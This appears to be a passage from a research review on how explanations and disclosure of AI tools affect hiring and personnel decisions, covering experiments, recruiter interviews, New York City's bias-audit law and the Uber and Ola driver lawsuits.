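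With the second pair of figures, the average effect is 0.73 × 4.3 − 0.27 × 4.6, a gain of about 1.9 points. It would remain positive as long as the AI was right more than about 52% of the time. Explanations could therefore improve an employer's decisions on average while making them worse for the applicants whom the tool misjudges.

According to the verification account, an explanation that people can check should avoid this trade-off. The bar charts in the experiments by Cecil and colleagues are a difficult case for this account, because participants could check them against the CV, yet the charts did not significantly improve decisions. If every bar was green and the AI still called the applicant unsuitable, participants did not even need the CV to see that the advice contradicted the chart.

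Effort may be part of the reason. To check most of the bars, participants had to look up the criteria in the CV, which was already their task. They also knew that a mistake would have no real consequences. Easier checking and higher pay both reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, and researchers could test the same changes with these charts.

However, payment alone may not keep people from relying too much on AI advice. Chen and colleagues paid participants for each correct decision and had them commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's, an order that employers often hope will protect independent judgment. Participants who read the AI's reasoning still gave its advice too much weight.

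More promising designs direct people's attention without giving them an answer. The business school journal Knowledge at Wharton describes research in which an AI recommended moves to some game players and only told others when to think carefully. Both kinds of advice improved play compared with no AI support. The recommendations helped more with the immediate move, but the prompts to think also led to stronger play in the moves that followed.

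A similar signal could show recruiters which applications the tool is least certain about, without revealing the scores until they have read those applications. As in the game, this would reduce accuracy somewhat if the tool is better than the recruiter. But it would direct the recruiter's time to the cases where a second opinion is most useful.

How an employer presents the tool may also affect how carefully people check it. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), by the consultancy BCG, reports a study of more than 1,200 managers in which managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers described the AI as an employee. They also held individuals less accountable for errors and the AI more accountable. An employer that gives its screening software a name and a job title may therefore make its recruiters less careful, whatever explanations the software provides.

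The guidance that corrected people's valuations of explanations in Chan's experiment would also be easy to adapt. Before a recruiter confirms a decision, the software could display the question, "What do you know about this applicant that is not in the file, and would it change any of the reasons given here?" This might help people combine their knowledge with the explanation, but Chan measured what participants would pay for an explanation, and none of these hiring experiments tested such a question.

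An employer can test its own explanations the way Hunsicker and colleagues did. It could give 40 recruiters a practice set of 20 applications, with deliberately wrong scores on five of them, and show explanations to half the group. If the recruiters who saw explanations corrected two wrong scores on average and the others corrected three, the employer should redesign the explanations, even if the recruiters liked them. It should also count the correct scores that each group changed, because recruiters who distrusted every score would catch all five errors but still make poor decisions.

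## Field experiments and experiments with groups of staff

In a field experiment, researchers or employers randomly assign people doing or applying for real work to different tools or information. Participants can gain or lose pay or a job, and workers may deal with the tool daily for weeks. Researchers can also record what people do, such as how much debt workers collect or whether applicants finish an interview.

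The most direct test of explanations would be to give some workers the reasons for an AI's score, withhold them from others, and follow both groups for months. None of the recent field experiments in hiring, work assignment or appraisal described here did this. They varied other things, such as whether staff knew that AI was involved or who could see how much staff relied on it, so their evidence about explanations is indirect.

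### Imagined and experienced AI managers

In *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) argue that scenario studies make people's reactions to AI managers look too negative and that case studies make them look too positive. People who have to imagine an AI manager underestimate how well they would adapt, and may rely on press reports about places like Amazon's warehouses. They may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. For example, someone who can't tell how fair an AI manager would seem after six months may instead report how they feel about switching to one today.

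Case studies cover companies that already use these tools, which tend to be the companies where the tools fit best. Workers who disliked the tools may have left. Those who stayed may praise the tools because they fear for their jobs and suspect that management will read their answers. Case studies also usually lack a comparable group with human managers.

In a survey of 488 people in the UK by Dong and colleagues, 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, about twice the share who disapproved of AI assistants or co-workers. Acceptance correlated only weakly with whether people thought an AI manager would be competent (0.15). It correlated more strongly, and negatively, with whether they expected to lose their autonomy (−0.46) or have no channel for appeal (−0.43).

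Dong and colleagues then hired 504 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to take a 100-question personality test. The workers knew that either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether they had answered seriously, and that a $1.30 bonus depended on the result. The next day, 363 returned to learn the result, which the researchers had deliberately reversed for half.

Whether the algorithm or the researcher judged the workers made no significant difference to their effort, motivation, sense of fairness or willingness to do similar work again. Under the algorithm, 63.9% took the test seriously, compared with 64.3% under the researcher. The verdict mattered far more than who gave it, and workers who took the test seriously but lost the bonus thought the evaluation unfair in both cases.

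The contrast with the survey is large, but it doesn't prove that people stop disliking AI managers once they have experience with them. The survey asked about replacing managers in general, while the experiment involved one short task for people who already got their work through a website. These workers had no manager to replace, and they were paid $1.30 rather than a salary. Dong and colleagues also warn that their result does not justify hiding AI management from workers.

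### Telling staff that AI wrote their feedback

In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied 265 recent recruits at a large financial company in Asia. The recruits worked in a call centre collecting overdue loans, and all were still on probation. For a month, they received a daily email about mistakes in their calls. AI wrote the feedback for half of them, and experienced managers wrote it for the other half. The company also decided at random whether to tell each employee that the feedback came from AI or from a manager, so about half were told the wrong source.

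Everyone made 100 calls a day to randomly assigned borrowers. The table shows the average amount each employee collected per day, in units of local currency worth about 14 US cents each.

| Who wrote the feedback | Whom employees were told it came from | Month before | Month of the experiment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 9,401 | 11,212 | 1,811 |
| AI | A manager | 9,565 | 11,882 | 2,317 |
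| A manager | AI | 9,614 | 9,994 | 380 |
| A manager | A manager | 9,579 | 10,489 | 910 |

On average, employees who received AI feedback collected 12.9% more than those who received feedback from managers. The AI pointed out about 24 mistakes per email, compared with 11 for managers. But employees who believed their feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager, and this loss was about the same whether AI or a manager had actually written it. Their increase in collections over the previous month was smaller by a little more than $70 a day per employee.

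Tong and colleagues found that employees who were told that AI had written their feedback trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. They also learned less. Among employees whose feedback did come from AI, those who knew this had corrected 14 of their mistakes by the fourth week, while those who believed a manager had written it had corrected 18. The researchers think that distrust and fear caused the poorer results, but they call this evidence suggestive because they could not assign those feelings at random.

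The experiment varied disclosure but not explanation, as every email contained something close to a good local explanation. Each email reproduced the part of the call with the mistake, highlighted the words, and recommended a better script. Employees could easily check this against what they remembered, yet disclosure still reduced their performance. The loss might have been greater without these details, but every group received them, so the experiment could not test this.

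A new employee also can't tell from an explanation of her mistakes whether the software will replace her. Tong and colleagues recommend that companies tell staff about the purpose, benefits and scope of such a system, but they did not test this. A sentence about who would see the AI's assessments, and whether they could count towards dismissal, might have helped a worried employee more than a clearer explanation of her mistakes.

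The company deceived the most productive group. An employer that must by law disclose its use of AI could not do the same, so the useful comparison is between the two groups that were told the truth. Employees who knew their feedback came from AI increased their collections by 1,811 a day, twice the increase among those who knew theirs came from a manager. Disclosure reduced the company's gain from using the AI, but the gain was still large.

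The loss from disclosure was smaller among employees who had been with the company longer. Tong and colleagues suggest giving AI feedback to veterans and having human managers give feedback to novices. But nobody in the experiment had worked there for more than seven months, so it provides little evidence about long-serving employees.

Company policy also forbade employees to share their feedback with colleagues. This kept the four groups separate, as the experiment required, but prevented the conversations in which a team normally forms an opinion of a tool.

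### An opaque tool that staff followed more often

One field experiment varied how well people could understand an algorithm, but it concerned stock allocation, not personnel decisions. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees of a large fashion company who decided how many products to send to each store. The employees had help from either an interpretable model or an opaque one that performed about as well. When they felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model and made better decisions with it.

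The researchers then conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees and proposed two explanations. The first, which they call overconfident troubleshooting, is that people who can see how a model works may reject its advice because they think they understand a complex process better than they do. The second, social proofing, is that people who are unsure may follow a model they can't understand if respected colleagues helped develop and test it.

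Managers could easily make the first mistake with the promotion formula. A manager who sees a score of 3.3 might add half a point because the employee is excellent at sales, although sales already make up half the score. HR employees in Cecil and colleagues' experiments also overruled the AI too often.

The finding is still a weak argument for opaque personnel tools. Following the model more closely helped the fashion company because the model's recommendations were good. A retailer also soon sees whether a store sells its coats, whereas an employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have worked. Applicants may also need to know the reasons for a decision in order to object to it.

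### What applicants do when they know AI is involved

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report by far the largest of these experiments. A recruitment company in the Philippines randomly assigned about 67,000 applications for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision.

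About 5% of the applicants interviewed by the AI ended the call because they didn't want to talk to one, and another 7% had technical trouble. Of the applicants who got an offer, 92.1% accepted after an AI interview and 93.6% after a human one, a gap that could be due to chance. Applicants were about equally willing to recommend the company after an AI interview (8.97 out of 10) and a human one (8.84). They found the AI less natural, but only 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% after a human interview. These ratings come from a survey that only 14% of the invited applicants completed, so some of the most annoyed applicants may not be represented.

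When applicants could choose between a human and an AI interviewer, 78% chose the AI. This figure probably overstates their enthusiasm, because the AI called applicants who hadn't chosen in time, explained how it worked, and asked which interviewer they preferred. At that point, continuing with the AI was the easier option. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI.

AI interviews led to more job offers (9.7% of applications against 8.7%), and more of those applicants were still in the job a month later. In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that the people hired were no less productive. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid post as Chief AI Economist at the recruitment company.

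This is strong evidence that applicants will talk to an AI when they know it is one, at least for this kind of job. It doesn't show that they would accept an AI's decision, because recruiters made the decisions in every group. It also doesn't show how much the promise of a human decision helped, because every applicant who spoke to the AI heard that promise.

Applicants were far less willing to take part in another hiring experiment. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes a job advertisement for a junior software engineer that drew 34,493 applications. The recruitment platform micro1, which employs two of the researchers, required a randomly chosen group of applicants to complete an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. About 75% of that group never completed it.

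The comparison group had no interview, so the experiment can't distinguish applicants who dropped out because they disliked the AI from those who didn't want to spend 40 minutes on one application. Qualifications, experience and gender explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Five months later, 21% of the applicants who had completed the interview and failed it reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who had not completed it. Aka and colleagues infer that completing the interview mostly reflects how keenly someone is looking for work.

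*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) included a human alternative. According to Aka and colleagues, the study randomly assigned roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs to a live online interview, no interview, or a recorded interview assessed by AI. The AI-assessed interview reduced the number who continued by about 53%, and it particularly deterred women and the most qualified applicants. But the recorded interview had neither a human interviewer nor a human assessor, and the absence of either could have put people off.

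The Philippine interviews were shorter, at 10 to 20 minutes, and the AI phoned the applicants. These two differences may explain more of the gap in participation than applicants' knowledge or beliefs about AI. A clear explanation of the scoring would not reduce the 40 minutes a busy applicant would have to spend.

In a second experiment by Aka and colleagues, all 1,108 candidates completed the AI interview, but only some recruiters received the AI's report, which gave an overall score and a rating for each skill. Hiring managers who did not know about this difference then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. They passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The margin of error is wide, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

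The report gave recruiters new information about candidates rather than explaining a score they already had. To isolate the effect of an explanation, the platform would have to show one group of recruiters only the overall score and another group the score with the skill ratings. The report also linked to the video and transcript of the interview, so recruiters could have checked the AI's ratings, but they typically didn't open the link.

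### An algorithm that assigned cases in Peru

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) tested a scheduling tool at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Analysts received their list of cases from either a manager or an algorithm. The share of cases they completed on time fell by 5 percentage points with the algorithm's lists.

The analysts may have resented the algorithm, but its lists may also have suited them less well than the managers' lists did. Poorer work under an algorithm therefore does not by itself show that staff reject it, and explaining a bad allocation would not improve the allocation.

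The researchers also attached a suggested completion date to randomly chosen cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 points. If the two effects are additive, the dates would offset most of the loss from the algorithm. As on the mock work platform, practical information about the task helped even though it didn't explain the algorithm.

### How using AI looks to an evaluator

People may also reject advice that they understand and believe, because they worry about how following it will look. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers on the online labour market Upwork to categorise images. For each image, they gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The job paid $10, and an HR specialist's ratings of the workers would help decide which 30% could return for the same job at double pay.

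In one group, the specialist saw only how accurate each worker was. In another, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. The workers knew which group they were in, and they knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they were likely to be with the same AI next time.

| | Switched to the AI's answer | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist sees accuracy only | 30.5% | 79.1% |
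| Specialist also sees use of AI | 26.2% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible followed it less and made more mistakes. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing when to switch. They passed up good advice to look better, although only accuracy was supposed to count.

Almog also found that the workers were afraid of seeming unsure of their own judgment. After the task, they chose whether the employer's public feedback on their profile should praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. More than twice as many chose confidence when the feedback would also show how much they had used the AI.

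Their fear was well founded. When returning workers rated one another, they lowered a colleague's rating slightly more for following the AI three extra times than for giving one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking an accurate partner.

Workers in a third group were reassured that the specialist knew all the candidates had strong records on Upwork, but they avoided the AI's advice just as the second group had. The message addressed the workers' quality, but it did not tell them that the specialist would regard following the AI as good judgment, which might have been more effective.

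Recruiters and managers face pressure similar to that in the image-sorting task when their superiors can see how often they agree with a tool, although sorting images is not a personnel decision. Colorado's new rules may add to this pressure by giving employers a reason to count how often each recruiter decides against the tool. A recruiter who knows about the count may overrule a sound recommendation just to appear independent.

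Explaining the recommendation would not remove that motive. It might help indirectly, by giving the recruiter a reason he could write down for agreeing with the tool, but Almog did not test this. An employer could also have superiors review how often a recruiter was right to agree or disagree, rather than how often he agreed. He would then have less reason to disagree for show.

### Workers who negotiated a tool's design

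Milanez (2025), in the OECD working paper *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, examined what happens when staff can change the tool, which explanations leave as it is. Her laboratory experiment with workers in three German manufacturing firms used a simulated algorithmic management system. Changes to the simulation affected both the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs. Workers, managers and works council representatives consulted on which design to adopt.

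The results show that such consultation can lead to an agreed design that both sides expect to preserve the productivity gains and improve the jobs. Suppose a packing system sets each worker a target and displays everyone's speed on a screen in the hall. Managers want to keep the targets, while the workers object mostly to the screen. If the screen adds little to output, both sides gain by keeping the targets and showing each worker only her own speed. Explaining to a worker that she ranked fourteenth because she packed 52 boxes an hour would not have removed the screen.

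The evidence is encouraging but limited. The participants judged a simulation, so nobody knows whether the agreed design would have worked as expected on a real production line, or whether workers would still have supported it a year later. Firms that volunteer for such experiments may also get on better with their works councils than most firms do. Milanez calls for studies with more participants, industries and countries.

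The legal rights of German works councils also give managers a reason to reach an agreement. In a company without a council, managers can consult staff and still buy the system they had already chosen. Staff who notice this may trust the tool less than if nobody had consulted them.

### Having a say compared with receiving an explanation

No experiment described here compared giving staff a say in a tool with explaining the same tool to them, but several results suggest that a say may increase acceptance more. In the study by Dargnies and colleagues, removing gender from the hiring algorithm's formula persuaded more workers to accept the algorithm than describing the formula did. In the British survey, people's acceptance of AI managers depended more on autonomy and the chance to appeal than on competence. At the fashion company, the involvement of respected colleagues may have persuaded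 employees to follow a model that nobody had explained to them.

These results are only suggestive. The workers in the hiring experiment had not asked for the change, the survey shows a correlation, and the account of the fashion company is based on interviews with a few employees.

Consultation also depends on explanation, since a works council can't negotiate the weight given to years of service unless it knows the formula includes them. Figures on how each alternative would affect different groups of staff would also help the council.

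Having a say in the rule also does little to help someone whom the tool has scored wrongly, like the employee with the mistyped peer rating. The majority may agree on a rule that favours itself. For example, a council of long-serving staff could keep length of service at 20% of the score, and the employee with two years' service would lose her promotion under a rule that her colleagues had negotiated.

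Job applicants are in an even weaker position. They don't know one another, they have usually moved on before anyone could consult them, and the current staff who speak for the workforce may have different interests. Giving applicants an explanation and a right to have a person review the decision is more realistic than involving them in decisions about the tools.

To compare explaining a tool with giving workers a say in its design, researchers would have to assign whole workplaces at random, because colleagues talk to each other and a team usually shares one tool. Suppose a delivery company has 12 depots with 50 workers each. Three depots get an explanation of the scheduling software, three get a say in its design, three get both, and three get neither. The researchers then count refused shifts, complaints and resignations for a year.

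The 600 workers would provide much less information than 600 workers from separate workplaces, because workers in one depot share a manager and influence one another. The usual correction divides the total by 1 + (workers per depot − 1) × the correlation between workers in the same depot. With 50 workers per depot and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample is 600 ÷ 5.9, or about 102 workers. With sixty depots of ten workers each, it would be about 316. A reliable comparison would therefore need dozens of workplaces, far more than the three firms in the German experiment.

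## Studies of tools in use and of compliance with disclosure rules

Few companies would let researchers choose at random which of dozens of workplaces receive explanations. Researchers can more easily interview recruiters who use a tool, check whether employers publish what the law requires, or follow workers who take a platform to court. Such studies show how people produce, ignore and fight over explanations outside an experiment. They can't measure how much an explanation changes acceptance on average, because employers decide what to explain. A company that explains its tool well may also pay well or answer complaints quickly, and its staff may accept the tool for those reasons.

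### Recruiters who feel in control

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals between September and December 2025 about their use of generative AI, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and programs that summarise interviews. The researchers encouraged participants to reconstruct their most recent hire, which let them compare the control recruiters thought they had with what the recruiters described doing.

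Participants overwhelmingly said that they made the hiring decisions and that AI did low-level work. One recruitment director said his company didn't use AI for any real hiring decisions. But his team had Gemini transcribe conversations with the hiring manager about a new job and turn them into interview questions and a scoring rubric. He saw little need to work on them much further.

A senior recruiter used an AI agent to screen applications and said she could "almost blindly" move the 15% it approved to an interview. She still felt in control, because she was responsible for the result and the agent did only what she told it to. Another recruiter saw no need to double-check the applicants her office's AI filter had rejected. A third put AI summaries of his interviews in the file for the hiring manager. He said people very rarely reviewed the full transcripts, which were also available.

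Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring. It helps determine what counts as a good answer and which parts of an interview the manager reads, before anyone would say a decision has been made.

Explaining a score does not reveal this kind of influence. Suppose an AI drafts a rubric for a sales job and includes experience with large corporate clients, which the hiring manager never mentioned. An applicant loses two points for lacking it. If the recruiter saw a faithful explanation of that deduction, he would probably accept it, because the item is in the rubric. To catch the mistake, he would have to know that nobody at the company had asked for that experience.

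Staff on the recruitment director's team similarly used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. They only later wondered whether they should have asked applicants about its seventh item, which should not have been in the rubric and distorted the ranking of candidates.

Laws that depend on human involvement may miss this influence too. Surati and colleagues argue this about the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, because generative AI shapes the material a person then uses to decide. Colorado's rules have a similar problem, since an employer can point to the other information a manager reviewed. If the manager read an AI-written summary of the interview instead of the transcript, that information also came from software.

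It is unclear how common these habits are. Surati and colleagues recruited 19 participants by writing to 560 people on LinkedIn and another three through personal contacts. All of them already used generative AI. The researchers did not watch anyone work or compare summaries with transcripts, so they can't say how often the AI was wrong. If the agent's 15% were the best applicants, checking them all again would have wasted the recruiter's time. At least one participant was aware of the AI's influence and said openly that recruiters rely on the information it gives them.

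### Pressure to use AI, and distrust of applicants who use it

Many of these recruiters had little choice about using AI. One company had made using AI a corporate goal for the coming year and told every department to look for ways to use it more. Other recruiters feared they would fall behind faster colleagues or competitors.

Applicants use AI too, which makes it easier to apply for jobs that don't suit them. Recruiters said they needed AI filters to cope with the number of applications. They also distrusted applications that matched the job description too well, and one saw bold type as a warning sign. Several relied instead on gut feeling or whether a candidate would fit the company's culture, and one of them acknowledged that this left a lot of room for bias.

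Because of this distrust, a recruiter may trust a score less when the tool's explanation credits the applicant with a close match to the job description, even if the explanation is faithful and she wrote every word of her CV herself. If he then rejects her because her CV seems too polished, she will not learn why from an explanation of her high score.

Recruiters also need some knowledge of their own to judge a tool's reasons. One participant, who placed people in technology jobs, had AI explain each job description in layman's terms and write the screening questions. She said she was really just reading from a prompter and that proper training would have taught her much more. If the AI misunderstood a technology, she would be unlikely to notice the same misunderstanding in its reasons for rejecting someone. A junior recruiter was trying to rely less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to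 it. Some explanations do teach people something, though. Another participant had learned to write Excel formulas because ChatGPT told her why hers didn't work.

Opinions of the benefits varied. One director said AI could save 60% of the working day, while another recruiter had not seen any company's placements rise sharply. Surati and colleagues also report that companies were hiring people who didn't stay long, but this is based on a few recruiters' impressions. In the far larger Philippine field experiment, AI interviews led to more hires who were still in the job after a month.

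Surati and colleagues suggest making recruiters explain their own judgment before they see the AI's material. The hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang gives some reason to doubt that this would work, because its participants committed to an answer first and still gave the AI's advice too much weight. But they did not have to write down their reasons, and doing so might make people more willing to defend their own judgment.

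### Earlier accounts from HR teams

For *The evaluation of the black box problem for AI-based recommendations*, Ochmann, Zilker and Laumer (2021) interviewed 21 experts in Germany, of whom nine worked in recruiting, seven in AI and five in law or data protection. The experts regarded opacity as a serious obstacle because a recruiter remains responsible for a decision even if she can't tell what the recommendation was based on. One expert wanted users to be able to ask the system when it had filtered out a particular candidate.

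Ochmann and colleagues derived two propositions from the interviews. The first is that the more people are aware of a tool's opacity and think it matters, the less they like its recommendations. The second is that this effect should be stronger when the employer makes them use the tool. For example, a recruiter who has to accept the results of a CV-reading program would mind its opacity more than one who gets suggestions from a job platform and can ignore them.

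These propositions are plausible, but the researchers did not measure either effect. Most of the interviewees also dealt with AI or other new technology in their daily work, so they had probably thought more about black boxes than the average recruiter.

If the second proposition is right, the pressure on the American recruiters should have made them particularly wary of opaque tools. Some were wary, and one didn't trust AI to screen applicants at all, but others had stopped checking its work. The two groups studied differ in country, profession and the tools they used, so the contrast doesn't prove that attitudes have changed. One possible reason for it is that a ChatGPT summary doesn't seem opaque because it reads like a colleague's notes, whereas an unexplained score of 58 makes people ask where the number came from. In Ochmann and colleagues' proposed model, opacity puts people off only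 if they notice it.

HR staff can also influence a tool while developers are still building it. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021), in *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, followed the development of a hiring tool at a large international organisation for two years. The developers originally wanted to use data to predict who would do well, without involving HR experts. In the end, the developers and experts learned from each other and combined machine learning with the experts' knowledge.

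An ethnography like this can show how a tool and its users change together, which a short experiment would miss. But this one covers one organisation, and the experts learned about the tool and also helped to change it. It therefore can't show whether they would have accepted a finished product that came with a good explanation.

### The search for notices in New York

Public notices are, at least in principle, easier to check than interviews, which depend on what people choose to tell. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring and promotion tools to publish a yearly bias audit and notify candidates. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students searched in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began.

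| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about employers of warehouse or restaurant staff.

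It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of these employers broke the law, but Wright and colleagues explain why the figures don't show that. An employer's documents might be missing for any of these reasons:

- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has decided not to publish it.
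- It sends the notice to applicants by email or post.
- It posted the documents where the students couldn't find them.

The first reason is lawful. So is sending the notice privately, although that would not excuse a missing audit. The third may be lawful, because the law covers a tool only if the employer gives its output enough weight, but outsiders can't see how much weight the employer gives it. The public therefore cannot tell whether an employer without a notice has broken the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

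The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, which nobody outside the companies knows. If 60 did, the 18 published audits would mean that 30% complied with the duty to publish an audit, but if 300 did, the rate would be 6%.

Consumer Reports helped the researchers ask the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed. Another company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law thus changed that company's behaviour without giving any applicant an explanation. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also describes employers pulling back from the tools.

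### What applicants could learn from the documents

The students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit. Employers put the documents in website footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, often among privacy notices and diversity reports. One employer published an audit but introduced it with a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool. Only three notices mentioned the types of data the tool collected and used.

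The audits were mostly tables of impact ratios, with hardly any explanation. An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate of 40% by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio of 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American agencies regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

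A woman who found such a table couldn't tell from it whether a human recruiter would treat her more fairly. If women had an impact ratio of 0.85 with the tool and 0.75 with the company's recruiters, she might prefer the tool, but the law requires disclosure of only the first figure. She can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless a different law requires it.

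These documents therefore can't show how real applicants react to disclosure. Suppose an employer posts a notice and receives 10% fewer applications the next month. The notice might have put people off, but a rival's recruitment drive might have drawn them away instead, and most applicants would never have seen the notice. To measure the notice's effect, researchers would need employers to show it prominently to some randomly chosen applicants and not to others.

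### Why the published results look so good

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The tools may be that even-handed, but Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for companion research thought many, if not most, tools on the market would fall below 0.8. The research organisations Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society carried out that research on the new auditing business in late 2023. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

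Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad result private. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the people suing. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. The law may therefore discourage disclosure most when the results are bad, which is when applicants have the most reason to want it.

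Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law. The city had no central collection of audits, and some employers or auditors replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address, so applicants rejected the year before could no longer look up the audit that applied to them.

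Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 30 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool advanced six of them. If all 30 were women, the women's true rate would be 48 out of 130, or about 37%, and the ratio would fall to 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8 in the published audits. This does not prove that the true ratios were below 0.8, since the missing applicants could also have been men.

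Overall averages can also hide differences between jobs, and *Auditing the Audits* criticises the way many audits combine data. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency in which women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, which suggests no significant disadvantage. But the impact ratio for shortlisting was only 0.76 in full-time jobs and 0.79 in jobs with mid-range salaries. An audit that looked only at the overall figures, as New York's law allows, would have missed both gaps.

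### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings for July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

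The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving, for example, the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors. The department had picked these companies from lists of employers that had published audits, so these potential violations arose among employers that had made a visible effort to comply. The review did not cover the much larger number of employers that had published nothing.

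Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that June that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She added that it had not received many complaints and preferred to educate employers first. In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

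A lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when applicants don't know that a tool has scored them. Suppose 1,000 people apply to employers that use a covered tool but give no notice. If 5% of them suspect that a tool was used, and a tenth of those call the city to complain, it will get five calls. If three-quarters of the calls are misrouted, as in the Comptroller's test, the department will hear from about one person.

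The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better and to examine audits more thoroughly. But Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Those two steps would have helped most in enforcing the rules against employers that publish nothing.

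Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, now runs the department, and the city has given it more money, more staff and a research division. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects closer scrutiny of algorithmic decisions and advises companies to list the employment tools they use. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

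Wright and colleagues propose extending the law to any tool that assigns job seekers a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. They would also require employers to publish audits in a standard format in one place. Colorado's presumption of influence partly achieves the first proposal. With both changes, people could draw some conclusion from a missing audit, although an employer could still hide its use of a tool.

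### Drivers who took Uber and Ola to court

Applicants in New York often don't know that there is a tool to ask about, but drivers who work through an app know that software manages them, and some have gone to court to find out how. In 2020, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola began cases in Amsterdam, supported by a drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. They wanted their personal data and an explanation of how the platforms assigned rides, set fares and calculated ratings and fraud scores. Some also wanted to know why Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud.

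The Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers in April 2023. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the account closures, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic. It therefore treated the closures as automated decisions that Uber had to explain. It also ordered both companies to reveal more about their other automated decisions, and rejected trade secrecy as a sufficient reason to withhold this information.

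In October 2023, the Amsterdam district court found that Uber had still not adequately explained why it closed drivers' accounts, even though the drivers had already won the right to an explanation. The court ordered Uber to pay a penalty. About three years had passed since the drivers first went to court.

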